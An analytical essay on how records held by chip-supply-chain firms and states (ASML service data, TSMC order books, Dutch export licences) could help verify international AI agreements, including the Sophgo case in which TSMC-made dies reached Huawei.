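# Chokepoint states and firms as sources of information for verifying AI agreements: ASML, Taiwan and the chip supply chain

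## What would an AI inspectorate want to know about chips, and who holds that knowledge?

Training and running the most advanced AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, and several stages of making those chips depend on very few companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial seller of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms, two of them South Korean, make the memory used alongside those processors. These stages are chokepoints because others cannot easily bypass the few firms or states that control them. Governments have so far used chokepoints mainly to deny technology to others, especially China. But the same firms also keep records of what they made and who bought it, and those records might help check whether states are complying with an AI agreement.

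As of December 2026, an AI inspectorate, meaning an international organisation that checks whether the parties keep an AI agreement, exists only as an idea in research papers and draft treaties. The United States and China, whose consent matters most, have only begun to talk, and nothing announced so far provides for inspection. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit that month. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that they saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

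### Testing a declaration

Proposals for AI agreements usually start from self-reporting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) would require organisations with large clusters of AI chips to declare confidentially which clusters they own and what they use them for. A verifier would then test whether these declarations are accurate and complete. A state could cheat by misusing chips the verifier knows about or by keeping secret ones. A rational violator would choose the method least likely to be detected, so Baker and colleagues reason that a regime is about as strong as its weakest check.

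Supplier records are of little help with the misuse of known chips, because lithography companies and memory makers don't know what a chip will compute after it leaves the factory. The records could help inspectors find hidden chips, since someone made and sold each of them.

Locating AI chips is hard. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. It looked only for large data centres, and those it identified house only 15 per cent of the total. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller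 ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, the first part of verification to fail is finding hidden capacity. Monitoring every new chip from the moment it leaves the factory would help by keeping the hidden stock from growing. Inspectors would then have to search for unmonitored chips only once, when the agreement starts.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. The chips are made in fewer than 20 fabrication plants, while there are tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to hold AI chips. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a violator may not need a conspicuous building.

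An inspectorate would want to know how many AI chips each country can make, how many it has made or bought, where they are, and who operates them. No single firm knows all of this, and what each firm knows depends on its place in the supply chain.

### The supply chain and its record holders

Lithography machines use light to print an advanced chip's circuit onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells them. An older method, immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV), puts water between the lens and the wafer. ASML dominates this market too, but Nikon of Japan also sells immersion DUV machines. An inspectorate could use a list of who has which machines, and where, to estimate the maximum number of advanced chips a country can make. ASML has much of that list because it installs and services the machines it sells.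 The Dutch government has a less detailed version in its export licence files, which name the buyer and the stated end user, the organisation that is to operate the machine.

ASML in turn depends on two German firms, Zeiss for the optics in its machines and Trumpf for the lasers that drive the EUV light source. Each firm can count what it has delivered to ASML, and an inspector could use those counts to check ASML's production figures. Neither firm needs to know where the finished machines end up. The German government would be less helpful, since most dual-use goods (civilian goods with possible military uses) move between EU countries without an export licence.

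Japanese companies supply much of the equipment and materials used alongside lithography machines. Tokyo Electron makes the equipment that coats wafers with photoresist, the light-sensitive film that takes the pattern, and develops it after exposure. Lasertec makes machines that inspect EUV masks, the templates for the pattern. JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are among the largest makers of resist. Unlike a machine, resist gets used up and has to be reordered, so steady orders from a plant that has declared itself idle would give inspectors a reason to ask questions. The orders would be only weak evidence of AI chip production, though, because making phone processors also uses advanced resist.

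The next stage is the foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants run the process behind most AI chips. TSMC's order books record how many wafers of each design each customer bought. Unlike the toolmakers' records, which cover capacity, records from this stage onward cover output.

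High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made in separate factories. Koopmanschap and Barten list only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States as producers. Packaging then joins the memory to processor dies, which are cut from the wafer. The result is an accelerator, the finished unit that trains or runs AI models. TSMC also leads in packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at comparable scale or yield.

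*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes that chips take to the final customer after packaging. Some customers buy from the chip designer, such as Nvidia, and some from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro. Others buy through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Each sale creates an invoice and each border crossing creates a customs entry, but no single party sees the whole route. The data-centre operator knows exactly which chips it has installed, but its claims are the ones the inspectorate is trying to test.

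None of these firms publishes a catalogue of its records, so the third column of the table lists what a firm would need to keep in order to build, ship, invoice and service its goods.

| Stage | Leading firms | Records a firm would need to keep | Governments with licence or customs files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optics and lasers | Zeiss, Trumpf (Germany) | Units delivered to ASML | Germany, though little on trade inside the EU |
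| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon (Japan) for immersion DUV | Machines sold, installation sites, parts and service | Netherlands, Japan |
| Other tools and materials | Tokyo Electron, Lasertec, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical (Japan); Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US) | Tools sold and serviced; repeat orders for materials | Japan, US |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US) | Wafers made, by customer and design | Taiwan, South Korea, US |
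| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | Memory stacks shipped, by type and buyer | South Korea, US |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Finished accelerators and rejects | Taiwan |
| Chip design and first sale | Nvidia, AMD (US) | Units sold, first buyer | US |
| Servers and distribution | Super Micro, Dell, HPE (US), Lenovo (China), Gigabyte (Taiwan); distributors and resellers | Serial numbers, delivery addresses, next buyer | US and each country on the route |
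| Data centres | Cloud and AI companies | Chips installed, power used | Host country |

These records are useful largely because they can be compared. Nuclear inspectors compare what a plant received with what it can account for, a method called material accountancy, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats a registry of AI chips as its counterpart. If an accelerator needs eight stacks of memory and the memory makers report shipping eight million stacks for it, there should be about a million accelerators. If the packaging firm reports 900,000, somebody has to explain the other 800,000 stacks, which may be rejects, spares or still in a warehouse. To go unnoticed, a false total would have to match the records of companies in several countries.

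Arithmetic of this kind is better at detecting large discrepancies than small ones. A 1 per cent error on Epoch's figure of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000 chips, enough to fill some twenty sites of the size at which satellites start to become unreliable. Ordinary waste and late paperwork could easily produce an error that large.

The comparison also works only while the supply chain stays concentrated. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls the current concentration a governance asset because new chips come from a limited number of sources, and it urges governments to let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to accept verification. China already has a partial supply chain of its own, and Chinese firms hold the records for it.

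### Reports, answers and tips

An inspectorate could use the same sales ledger in three quite different ways.

- Routine reporting: the firm or its government sends in set figures at set intervals, such as machines shipped in the last quarter and the site of each.
- Answers to questions: the inspectorate already has a doubt, perhaps from a satellite image or an odd declaration, and asks the firm or state about one plant or one shipment.
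- Unprompted tips: the firm or state notices something that suggests a violation and passes it on without a request.

Routine reports cause the least political friction, because every supplier files them about every customer and no filing accuses anybody. They also give the inspectorate the baseline it needs to recognise anomalies. But they contain only the information that the form's drafters thought to request. The inspectorate can get much more detail by questioning a supplier, but this requires a prior suspicion and a right to ask. A tip from a supplier can reveal something the inspectorate had not thought to look for. It also exposes the supplier most, because somebody chose to send it and the accused government may well work out who. Weapons inspectors have used supplier records in more than one of these ways, with mixed results.

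In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off, which they call the "chokepoint effect", or watch what passes through, which they call the "panopticon effect". Their best-known case is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions, after strong American pressure.

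Governments have often cut customers off from the chip trade, and any monitoring has mostly served to enforce those restrictions. An inspectorate would need monitoring for the information itself, which the restrictions reduce, because a toolmaker that may no longer sell to a customer or service its machines soon stops learning about that customer. Each tightening of export controls on China therefore leaves suppliers knowing less about Chinese factories, though it may also keep those factories smaller. Another difference from the SWIFT case is that the US Treasury collected the data for American purposes, whereas a supplier state would be giving its information to an international body in which the customer's own government might have a vote.

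### What the treaty proposals ask of suppliers

The idea of counting chipmaking machines as well as chips dates back to at least 2023, when Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* outlined it as a hypothetical design, explicitly not a policy suggestion. Upstream factories would report how many cutting-edge machines they produce, and inspectors would monitor procurement. The most centralised suppliers might also have cameras and permanent checks at their gates. Inside the chip plants, inspectors would look for undeclared machines. This scheme gives toolmakers a larger role than any other described here.

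Scher and Thiergart focus more on the chips themselves. Under their scheme, key firms in the supply chain would register their production facilities with a central verifier. Firms would also document each transfer and period of storage of components. Inspectors would visit fabrication plants, audit inventories and interview employees to check that each plant has the capacity it claims and makes nothing undeclared. They think that tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years, but that other ways of making chips could undermine this, particularly if highly capable AI helps develop them.

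Baker and colleagues also include custody checks, but only for a random sample of chips, whose location and owner a verifier would confirm from manufacture to destruction. They rank documents from data-centre suppliers lower, among supplementary methods they describe as either very limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent. That seems a fair judgement of paperwork on its own. But they also observe that trying to evade a weak check can trigger a stronger one, since a state that hides a data centre in an unusual place may have to hire one of the few contractors able to build it.

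Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, separate unilateral verification, such as satellite images and espionage, from cooperative verification, in which the inspected state takes an active part. They argue that unilateral methods can give a broad picture of another state's investment in chips and power, but little reliable detail about what its computers do. Supplier records fit neither category neatly. Their main appeal is that they require cooperation from the supplier, not from the state under suspicion.

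The most detailed text is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, who say the political will for it does not exist today. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article V would require each party to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The list would give locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and parties would update it at least every 90 days.

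Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of chip plants and of "key inputs to chip production". Monitoring would start at fabrication, cover memory, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly, and then follow each new AI chip through sale and transfer until it is installed in a declared facility. Production of AI chips would stop where tracking is not feasible. Transfers of chips between parties would have a presumption of approval, but each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. ASML would thus need both governments' approval for every sale of a machine for making AI chips, even to a customer in a friendly country. An appendix also covers sales records for the previous few years from chip manufacturers, distributors and server makers. National authorities would review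 these records in full, and international inspectors could spot-check samples.

Proposals across the field have a similar emphasis. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight and find that seven include some form of chip location registry, six include production tracking, and three include inspections of chip plants. Harack and colleagues' proposal and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) are among those three. Nearly all of these measures are routine reporting, backed by inspections.

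None of the proposals described here makes supplier firms or supplier states formal informants, with a standing duty or a protected channel to report what they notice about their customers. Among the information-gathering methods in the eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten list whistleblower protection, interviews and human intelligence, and the monitoring of researchers' employment. The draft treaty comes closest, because its Article X names "suppliers" among the people who qualify for whistleblower protection and voids any confidentiality clause that would stop them from speaking. This would protect an individual, such as an ASML engineer who reported a hidden plant, but would give nothing comparable to ASML as a company or the Netherlands as a state. The treaty's Executive Council may put questions to parties and non-parties, and any party may share what it has gathered. The drafters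 also expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the Council, a description that presumably fits the Netherlands or South Korea, though they name no candidates.

Two provisions of Article X would make a supplier state hesitate to use these openings. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so China would see a Dutch or Korean report about a Chinese plant. An inspection of a suspected site also needs consensus on the Council, so China could block an inspection of its own territory. If it did, the United States would still have the report, and Article XII of the draft allows a party with credible evidence to take its own measures, up to military action as a last resort.

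## What does ASML learn from servicing its machines?

ASML services its lithography machines for years after selling them. According to ASML's *Customer Support*, over 10,000 engineers work on more than 5,000 machines in chip factories, or fabs, around the world. A stopped machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute, so owners want ASML staff nearby. This work gives ASML a running record of its installed base, the machines it has sold that are still in use. The record contains good information about the machines but little about the chips they help make, and its completeness depends partly on the customer.

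### Engineers, parts and upgrades

ASML's *Our business strategy*, from the company's 2025 annual report, describes the working day of Edison Alameda, who supports EUV machines in Chandler, Arizona. First-line engineers repair the machines in person. Alameda, on the second line, reads the machines' data traces remotely and coordinates the other engineers. His day begins with a report on customers' problems over the previous 12 hours and what the night team did about them. He also watches equipment-health dashboards so that he can plan maintenance before something fails.

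Local teams solve about 95 per cent of issues themselves. This suggests that ASML's staff in China, who are subject to Chinese law, have the fullest information about the machines there. Head office in the Netherlands may have only a summary.

Some of what these engineers know is never recorded. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes how one engineer caught a coming failure by feeling a slight warp in a cooling hose. People who work twelve-hour shifts inside a fab would probably also notice a new row of machines or a production line that has stopped running.

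Other services create clearer records. ASML keeps spare parts near its customers and meets more than 99 per cent of requests within 24 hours. A request for a part suggests that someone is trying to keep a particular machine running. ASML also refurbishes and upgrades machines, and supplies engineers and tools for moving them. A customer who uses this relocation service has to give ASML the new address.

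### Which data leave the fab

The annual report mentions over 100,000 sensors and actuators (devices that make physical adjustments) in ASML's lithography systems. That figure describes what the equipment generates, and much of the data may go no further than the machine's own controls. ASML's remote connection runs through secureWISE, a private network that links toolmakers with fabs. An ASML system engineer, Gerhardt (2025), in *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*, dates the company's use of the network to 2005 and lists what it allows:

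- downloading files, either on request or on a schedule;
- monitoring a machine's performance automatically;
- viewing the machine's screen, and taking control of it if the operator approves;
- sending authorised commands to the machine.

Each fab has its own secureWISE server. PDF Solutions, the American company that owns the network, says the server checks who is connecting, controls what they may do and logs their activity, including the time of each file transfer. In *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment*, the company tells toolmakers that they can collect log files every day from all their machines worldwide. But it also offers fabs control over their process data and their production recipes (the settings for making a particular product), so toolmakers need the fab's consent to collect the daily files.

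Fabs are cautious about giving that consent. When the pandemic stopped ASML's experts from travelling in 2020, they guided repairs remotely while engineers on site showed them the machine using headsets and smartphones. *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic* (Wolff Zatezalo, 2020) quotes an ASML support manager who called it "very taboo" to have a camera in the field, let alone one that streams.

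A fab can control what data leaves the plant without understanding all of it. @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, writes in *Lithography War* that the machines generate data that even the fabs running them cannot see. If that is right, a fab could easily withhold a log file but would find it hard to forge one, because it would not know what a genuine file should contain. The server's record of transfers might also help an inspector. If a government had declared a plant idle, regular uploads of production logs from its machines would need an explanation.

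### Practice in China

There is little public evidence on whether Chinese fabs give ASML the same access as others do. When PDF Solutions (2025) announced that it was buying secureWISE, it said the network served over 190 fabs and was installed in over 90 per cent of the world's fabs for 300 mm wafers, the size used for advanced chips. China has well over a tenth of those 300 mm fabs, so some Chinese fabs must use it. But the announcement does not break the figures down by country, and the plants that would interest an inspectorate most, such as the advanced lines of SMIC, China's largest foundry, could be among those without it.

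Staffing does differ for customers in China. After Washington tightened its export rules in October 2022, ASML told its American employees, including green card holders, to stop serving customers in China directly or indirectly, as Pan, Cao and Qu reported at the time. Under that instruction, an American with the same job as Alameda could not have helped with a machine in China, even remotely from Arizona.

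ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that a company can know a machine's running condition accurately only if the original maker maintains it, according to 王's *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (2026), an article for the Chinese news site Guancha. If ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, Fouquet said, they would not necessarily stop running, but ASML would lose "control" of them. He was arguing against a US bill that, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), would bar ASML from selling or servicing machines in China. ASML also earns money from service, which is another reason to discount his argument a little. But Gerhardt's slides, which had nothing to do with the bill, describe the same kind of monitoring.

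### What the record can establish

ASML knows where each machine it regularly services is, which model and upgrades it has, and whether it works. It is most certain of this for EUV machines, which need the most servicing. In June 2026, ASML relied on this knowledge to deny a US suggestion that an EUV machine had reached China. According to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the company argued that moving or running such a machine without ASML knowing would be close to impossible.

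ASML knows less about how much its customers produce. It evidently has some measure of how heavily they use their machines, because it attributed part of a 26 per cent rise in service and upgrade sales in 2025 to "higher levels of lithography tool use for certain customers". Heavy use shows that a plant is busy, but the plant could be making anything from phone processors to memory.

Servicing a machine gives ASML almost no information about whose chips it prints. The fab loads the masks itself, and the same machine can print phone chips and AI chips on the same day. An expert who saw all the exposure settings might work out the size of the die, and a very large die would be a sign of an accelerator, but those settings are part of the recipes that fabs prefer to keep private. ASML also doesn't need to know the fab's customer or the chip's final use to make a repair.

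### From machine time to finished wafers

An inspectorate might try to calculate a country's chip output from its lithography machines. *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, provides the numbers for a rough calculation. It covers immersion DUV machines, which Chinese fabs use for advanced chips because they cannot buy EUV machines.

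Most of the immersion machines that Chinese firms bought in 2024 can process between 275 and 330 wafers an hour. A machine that ran at the lower speed for all 8,760 hours of a year would make 2,409,000 passes, which Fedasiuk and Torres round to 2.4 million. A pass is one trip of one wafer through the machine. Since a wafer returns for layer after layer, the number of finished wafers is much smaller:

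finished wafers per year = (wafers per hour × 8,760 × share of the year at full speed) ÷ exposures per finished wafer

The number of exposures per wafer is the hardest figure to estimate. Fedasiuk and Torres write that a modern chip of the 7-nanometre class, the generation that SMIC has made without EUV, goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Immersion machines cannot print the dozen or so finest layers in a single exposure, so the fab exposes each of them two, three or four times, a technique called multi-patterning. If immersion machines did all 80 steps and 12 of those layers needed four exposures each, the total would be 116 exposures per wafer (68 + 48). But fabs usually print the coarser layers on older and cheaper machines. If the immersion machine handled only the 12 finest layers, it would make 24 exposures per wafer with double patterning and 48 with quadruple patterning.

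The table applies the formula to one machine at 275 wafers an hour, with results rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Immersion exposures per finished wafer | Full speed all year | 80% of the year | 60% of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (12 finest layers, double patterning) | 100,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| 48 (12 finest layers, quadruple patterning) | 50,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| 80 (every step, one exposure each) | 30,000 | 24,000 | 18,000 |
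| 116 (every step, finest layers quadrupled) | 21,000 | 17,000 | 12,000 |

The same machine could thus account for anywhere from 12,000 to 100,000 finished wafers a year. ASML could use its service data to narrow this range, since logs of stoppages would show roughly which column applies. The right row depends on how the fab has designed its process and divided the layers among its machines, which ASML may not know in detail.

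Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 or so immersion machines that Chinese firms bought in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre wafers. If each wafer needed 80 exposures and the machines ran at full speed all year, they would finish 2.7 million. If each wafer needed 116 exposures and the machines ran 60 per cent of the time, they would finish 1.1 million. "Several million" is therefore an upper limit, which assumes that the machines run almost without interruption or that other machines do much of the work. Fedasiuk and Torres argue for tighter export controls, including an end to the servicing of these machines in China, and a high estimate supports their case. They do call their analysis back-of-the-envelope.

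Even the lower figure is far more than a modest AI chip programme needs. The report cites a 2026 target of 1.6 million logic dies for Huawei, SMIC's main customer for AI chips. If 80 large dies fit on a wafer and only one in five works, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers. Fedasiuk and Torres cite that low yield for SMIC's more difficult 5-nanometre process. By the table, 100,000 wafers would take the immersion time of one to eight machines. @lithos_graphein puts the number of immersion machines in China at about 350.

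Counting machines would therefore do little to enforce a limit on Chinese AI chips, because China could stay within the count and still move a few machines from phone chips to accelerators. Knowing where each machine is would help inspectors more, since they could concentrate on the plants able to make accelerators. A plant with neither EUV nor immersion machines is very unlikely to be making advanced AI chips in quantity, though the presence of those machines is weaker evidence that a plant is making them.

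### What the Dutch government learns from licences

The Dutch government's licence files cover only some of these machines. Its controls on advanced DUV machines began in September 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, they applied to three immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. Fedasiuk and Torres write that the government extended the controls further in September 2024. A licence application lists the buyer, the end user, the model and the stated purpose.

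ASML can also need licences after a sale. Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade publication, reported in August 2024 that the company needed them for maintenance and spare parts on its top immersion machines in China. For those models, the Dutch government can learn that a machine is still in use and that its owner wants to keep it running. The government can also revoke a licence it has granted, as it partly did in late 2023 with one for two DUV models bound for China.

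These files have large gaps, though. Controls that began in 2023 produced no licence records for earlier sales, and Fedasiuk and Torres say that Chinese firms stocked up before the rules tightened. A machine sold before the controls began would enter the files only if it later needed a licensed part or service. Many other machines are of types that the controls do not cover. Yicai Global's *ASML China to Focus on Maintenance, Service, President Says* reports that ASML has nearly 1,400 lithography and measurement machines in China (after correction of an obvious misprint), about four times the estimated number of immersion machines.

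The stated purpose deserves particular caution because a buyer can truthfully say that it wants a machine for older kinds of chips and later use multi-patterning to make finer ones. A licence also does not give the ministry access to machine logs. If one licence covers many service visits in advance, the ministry may know which visits it has allowed but not which took place.

If an inspector compared the ministry's files with ASML's, much of the information in both would come from ASML, so a match would show that the company had been consistent with its government. Someone would still have to look to find out whether the machine is at the address, or at least check the customs entry and the buyer's declaration.

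### Resold machines and outside repairers

Lithography machines work for many years and can change owners. A second owner who wants ASML's help has a reason to identify itself to the company, because only verified owners and their employees can register for its customer portal. According to ASML's *Registering for CustomerNet*, the portal provides service documents and lists of spare parts. An owner who wants to stay unnoticed can forgo the portal and look for an independent repairer.

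Sources disagree about how well such repairs work. Fedasiuk and Torres say that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides, and they expect a service ban to hurt Chinese production. According to 王, Fouquet promised that somebody else would service the machines under another brand as soon as ASML left. He said that this had already happened to some of ASML's peers and that the affected fabs were still running. Both sides may be partly right, since a machine can keep working after its performance has declined.

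EUV machines would be much harder to keep running this way. Gilli and colleagues say they depend on a steady supply of parts, software updates and hands-on work from ASML, and that a support engineer trains for almost a year before working on one alone. If ASML heard nothing about an EUV machine for a long time, the machine would therefore probably have stopped running. If it heard nothing about an immersion machine, another firm could also have taken over the servicing.

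Outside repairers can also make ASML's description of a machine out of date by improving the machine's performance. A Tom's Hardware article on Chinese upgrades of older ASML machines notes that telling an ordinary replacement part from one that improves performance is technically and legally difficult, particularly when a third party does the work.

An inspectorate should therefore ask ASML for each machine's address and the date of ASML's last contact with it. The address is reliable if an engineer visited the machine last month, but it needs checking if ASML has had no contact since 2021. ASML has no service history for Chinese-made immersion machines, of which China planned to make five in 2026, according to Euronext (2026).

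### Could ASML switch the machines off?

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Two of the sources said ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, according to the South China Morning Post's version of the story, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024) adds that the shutdown would use the same channel as regular servicing and updates.

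The claim is plausible, because the service network can carry commands as well as files. But Gerhardt's slides do not mention a shutdown command, and the remote screen control they describe requires the operator's approval. An occupying army could also unplug the secureWISE server, which is inside the fab. ASML might still be able to stop the machines, though more slowly, by withholding parts and software.

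The story concerned only EUV machines, and ASML says it has never shipped one to China, so the story is not evidence that ASML can switch off the immersion machines in Chinese fabs. A Chinese fab manager who read it would still have a reason to restrict the connection, and each restriction would reduce the information ASML gets about the machine. An inspectorate that wanted the data could offer a connection that sent log files out but let no commands in. File downloads and commands are already separate items on Gerhardt's list, but Chinese engineers would want to test the separation themselves before relying on it.

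## What do a foundry's orders show, and what can they miss?

Unlike ASML's service records, a foundry's order books show how many chips it made, and TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. But in 2023 and 2024, TSMC made a very large number of AI dies apparently without knowing that they would end up with Huawei, which US sanctions barred it from supplying.

### The paper trail of an order

A foundry first checks who owns a new customer, where the customer operates and what it wants to make. The customer, or a design-services firm working for it, then sends a layout file, which describes the shapes in every layer of the chip. The foundry tests whether its process can print those shapes, and a mask shop turns the file into a set of masks. The foundry then processes wafers in numbered batches called lots.

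After several weeks or months of processing, a tester probes each die to see whether it works. The working dies then go to a packaging plant, which sends the finished parts to an address the customer supplies.

| Record | What it proves about the chip | What it proves about the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Only what the customer says it will make | Registered name, address and declared owners |
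| Layout file | Die size, process and circuit shapes | Who sent the file, who may not have designed the chip |
| Masks | That all wafers printed with them carry the same design | Who paid for the set |
| Wafer lots | Number of wafers, process and dates | Which account ordered them |
| Electrical tests | How many dies work, and how well | Very little |
| Packaging | How many dies and memory stacks are in each finished part | Who collects the finished parts |
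| Shipment | Quantity and date | The first delivery address |

A foundry's orders give much stronger evidence about a chip than about its buyer, because the foundry must know a die's exact dimensions to print it but doesn't need to know who will use it.

Even the evidence about the chip has gaps. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, describes several in the preamble to its 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse confidential material such as the design file, and it is hard to work out a chip's performance from that file anyway. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished product. A customer could order a die that looks too low-performance to need an export licence, then have a packaging firm build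 it into a product that needs one.

### Sophgo's order

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. It later accepted orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining equipment. A design firm has an ordinary reason to order processors, and Sophgo presented the ones it ordered as its own products.

In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyses chips, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, then the most advanced AI accelerator from a Chinese company. It found a die made by TSMC, although earlier reports had named SMIC as the manufacturer. According to The Japan Times (2024), TechInsights told TSMC about the finding before publishing it, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department around early October. Evertiq, an electronics news site, reports that TSMC also informed Taiwan's government.

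PhoneArena reports that TSMC then matched the die to a Sophgo design and suspended shipments to the company. Sophgo denied any direct business link with Huawei and, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, sent TSMC a report intended to show that it had played no part in a transfer.

DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* gives a slightly different account, in which TSMC went to the authorities after receiving a suspicious order for something resembling the Huawei processor. Both accounts could be true if another order arrived at about the time of the teardown. That would suggest TSMC's staff could recognise the design once they knew what to look for.

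On either account, TSMC had the decisive record long before it understood what the record showed. Its files contained the layout of the die, the name of the customer and the number of wafers, but it had no 910B to compare with the layout and no reason to make the comparison. An inspector who read the same files in early 2024 would have seen a Chinese design firm buying a lot of advanced processors. That might have prompted a question, but the evidence of a link to Huawei was outside the foundry.

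Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained from TSMC vary. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, for an estimate of up to two million dies. The word "chips" in the headline is misleading, because Huawei's later accelerator, the Ascend 910C, uses two of these dies. In August 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department that Huawei had obtained "millions" of dies and that TSMC had made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo. He took both figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

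If TSMC charged $10,000 for a wafer, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers. At 80 large dies to a wafer, that makes about four million dies before testing. Two million of them would work if the yield, the share of dies that work, was 50 per cent, and three million if it was 75 per cent. An inspectorate would therefore need the test results as well as the invoices to work out how many dies were usable.

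In January 2025, the US government put Sophgo on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to a company. The outcome for TSMC is less clear. TSMC said in October 2024 that it was not aware of being under investigation (TechNode, 2024). Almost two years later, Moolenaar's letter still describes a $1 billion penalty as "potential". It adds that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. A foundry that expects a large fine for what it finds has a reason not to search its old orders too carefully. An inspectorate that wanted foundries to search would probably have to offer some protection to those that report their own mistakes.

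### Taking the product apart

TechInsights found the die without seeing anyone's paperwork. In a teardown, analysts open the package, photograph the die and measure its features under a microscope. Foundries build transistors and wiring in slightly different ways, so analysts can use the measurements to identify which company made a die. Teardowns are a useful check on supplier records because they can expose a false statement even when it appears on every invoice.

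A teardown covers only one sample, though, and doesn't show how many others exist or who ordered them. TechInsights had a TSMC die but could not identify the customer from it. TSMC knew who the customer was but not where the dies had gone, so no one could trace the supply route until the two companies combined what they knew.

A sample can also be misleading about when the foundry supplied the dies. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the Ascend 910C. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the firm had found TSMC dies in several samples, along with older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC had halted shipments to Sophgo a year earlier, so the dies probably came from a stockpile. But it is hard to distinguish old stock from an ongoing leak by examining the silicon alone. TSMC's lot records might settle the question if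 the die carried a mark linking it to a particular batch.

Teardowns also require having the product. Huawei sells its accelerators, so a determined buyer can obtain one. A government that made accelerators only for a secret data centre would not sell any. An AI agreement could let inspectors send a few randomly chosen accelerators from declared sites to a laboratory. This would expose false claims about the chips at those sites, but it would not find undeclared sites.

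### The American due-diligence rule

The January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security was meant to close the gap that Sophgo had used. Until then, foundries had to watch for warning signs, such as a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The agency had concluded that some chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits, and that customers could misstate their chips' capabilities.

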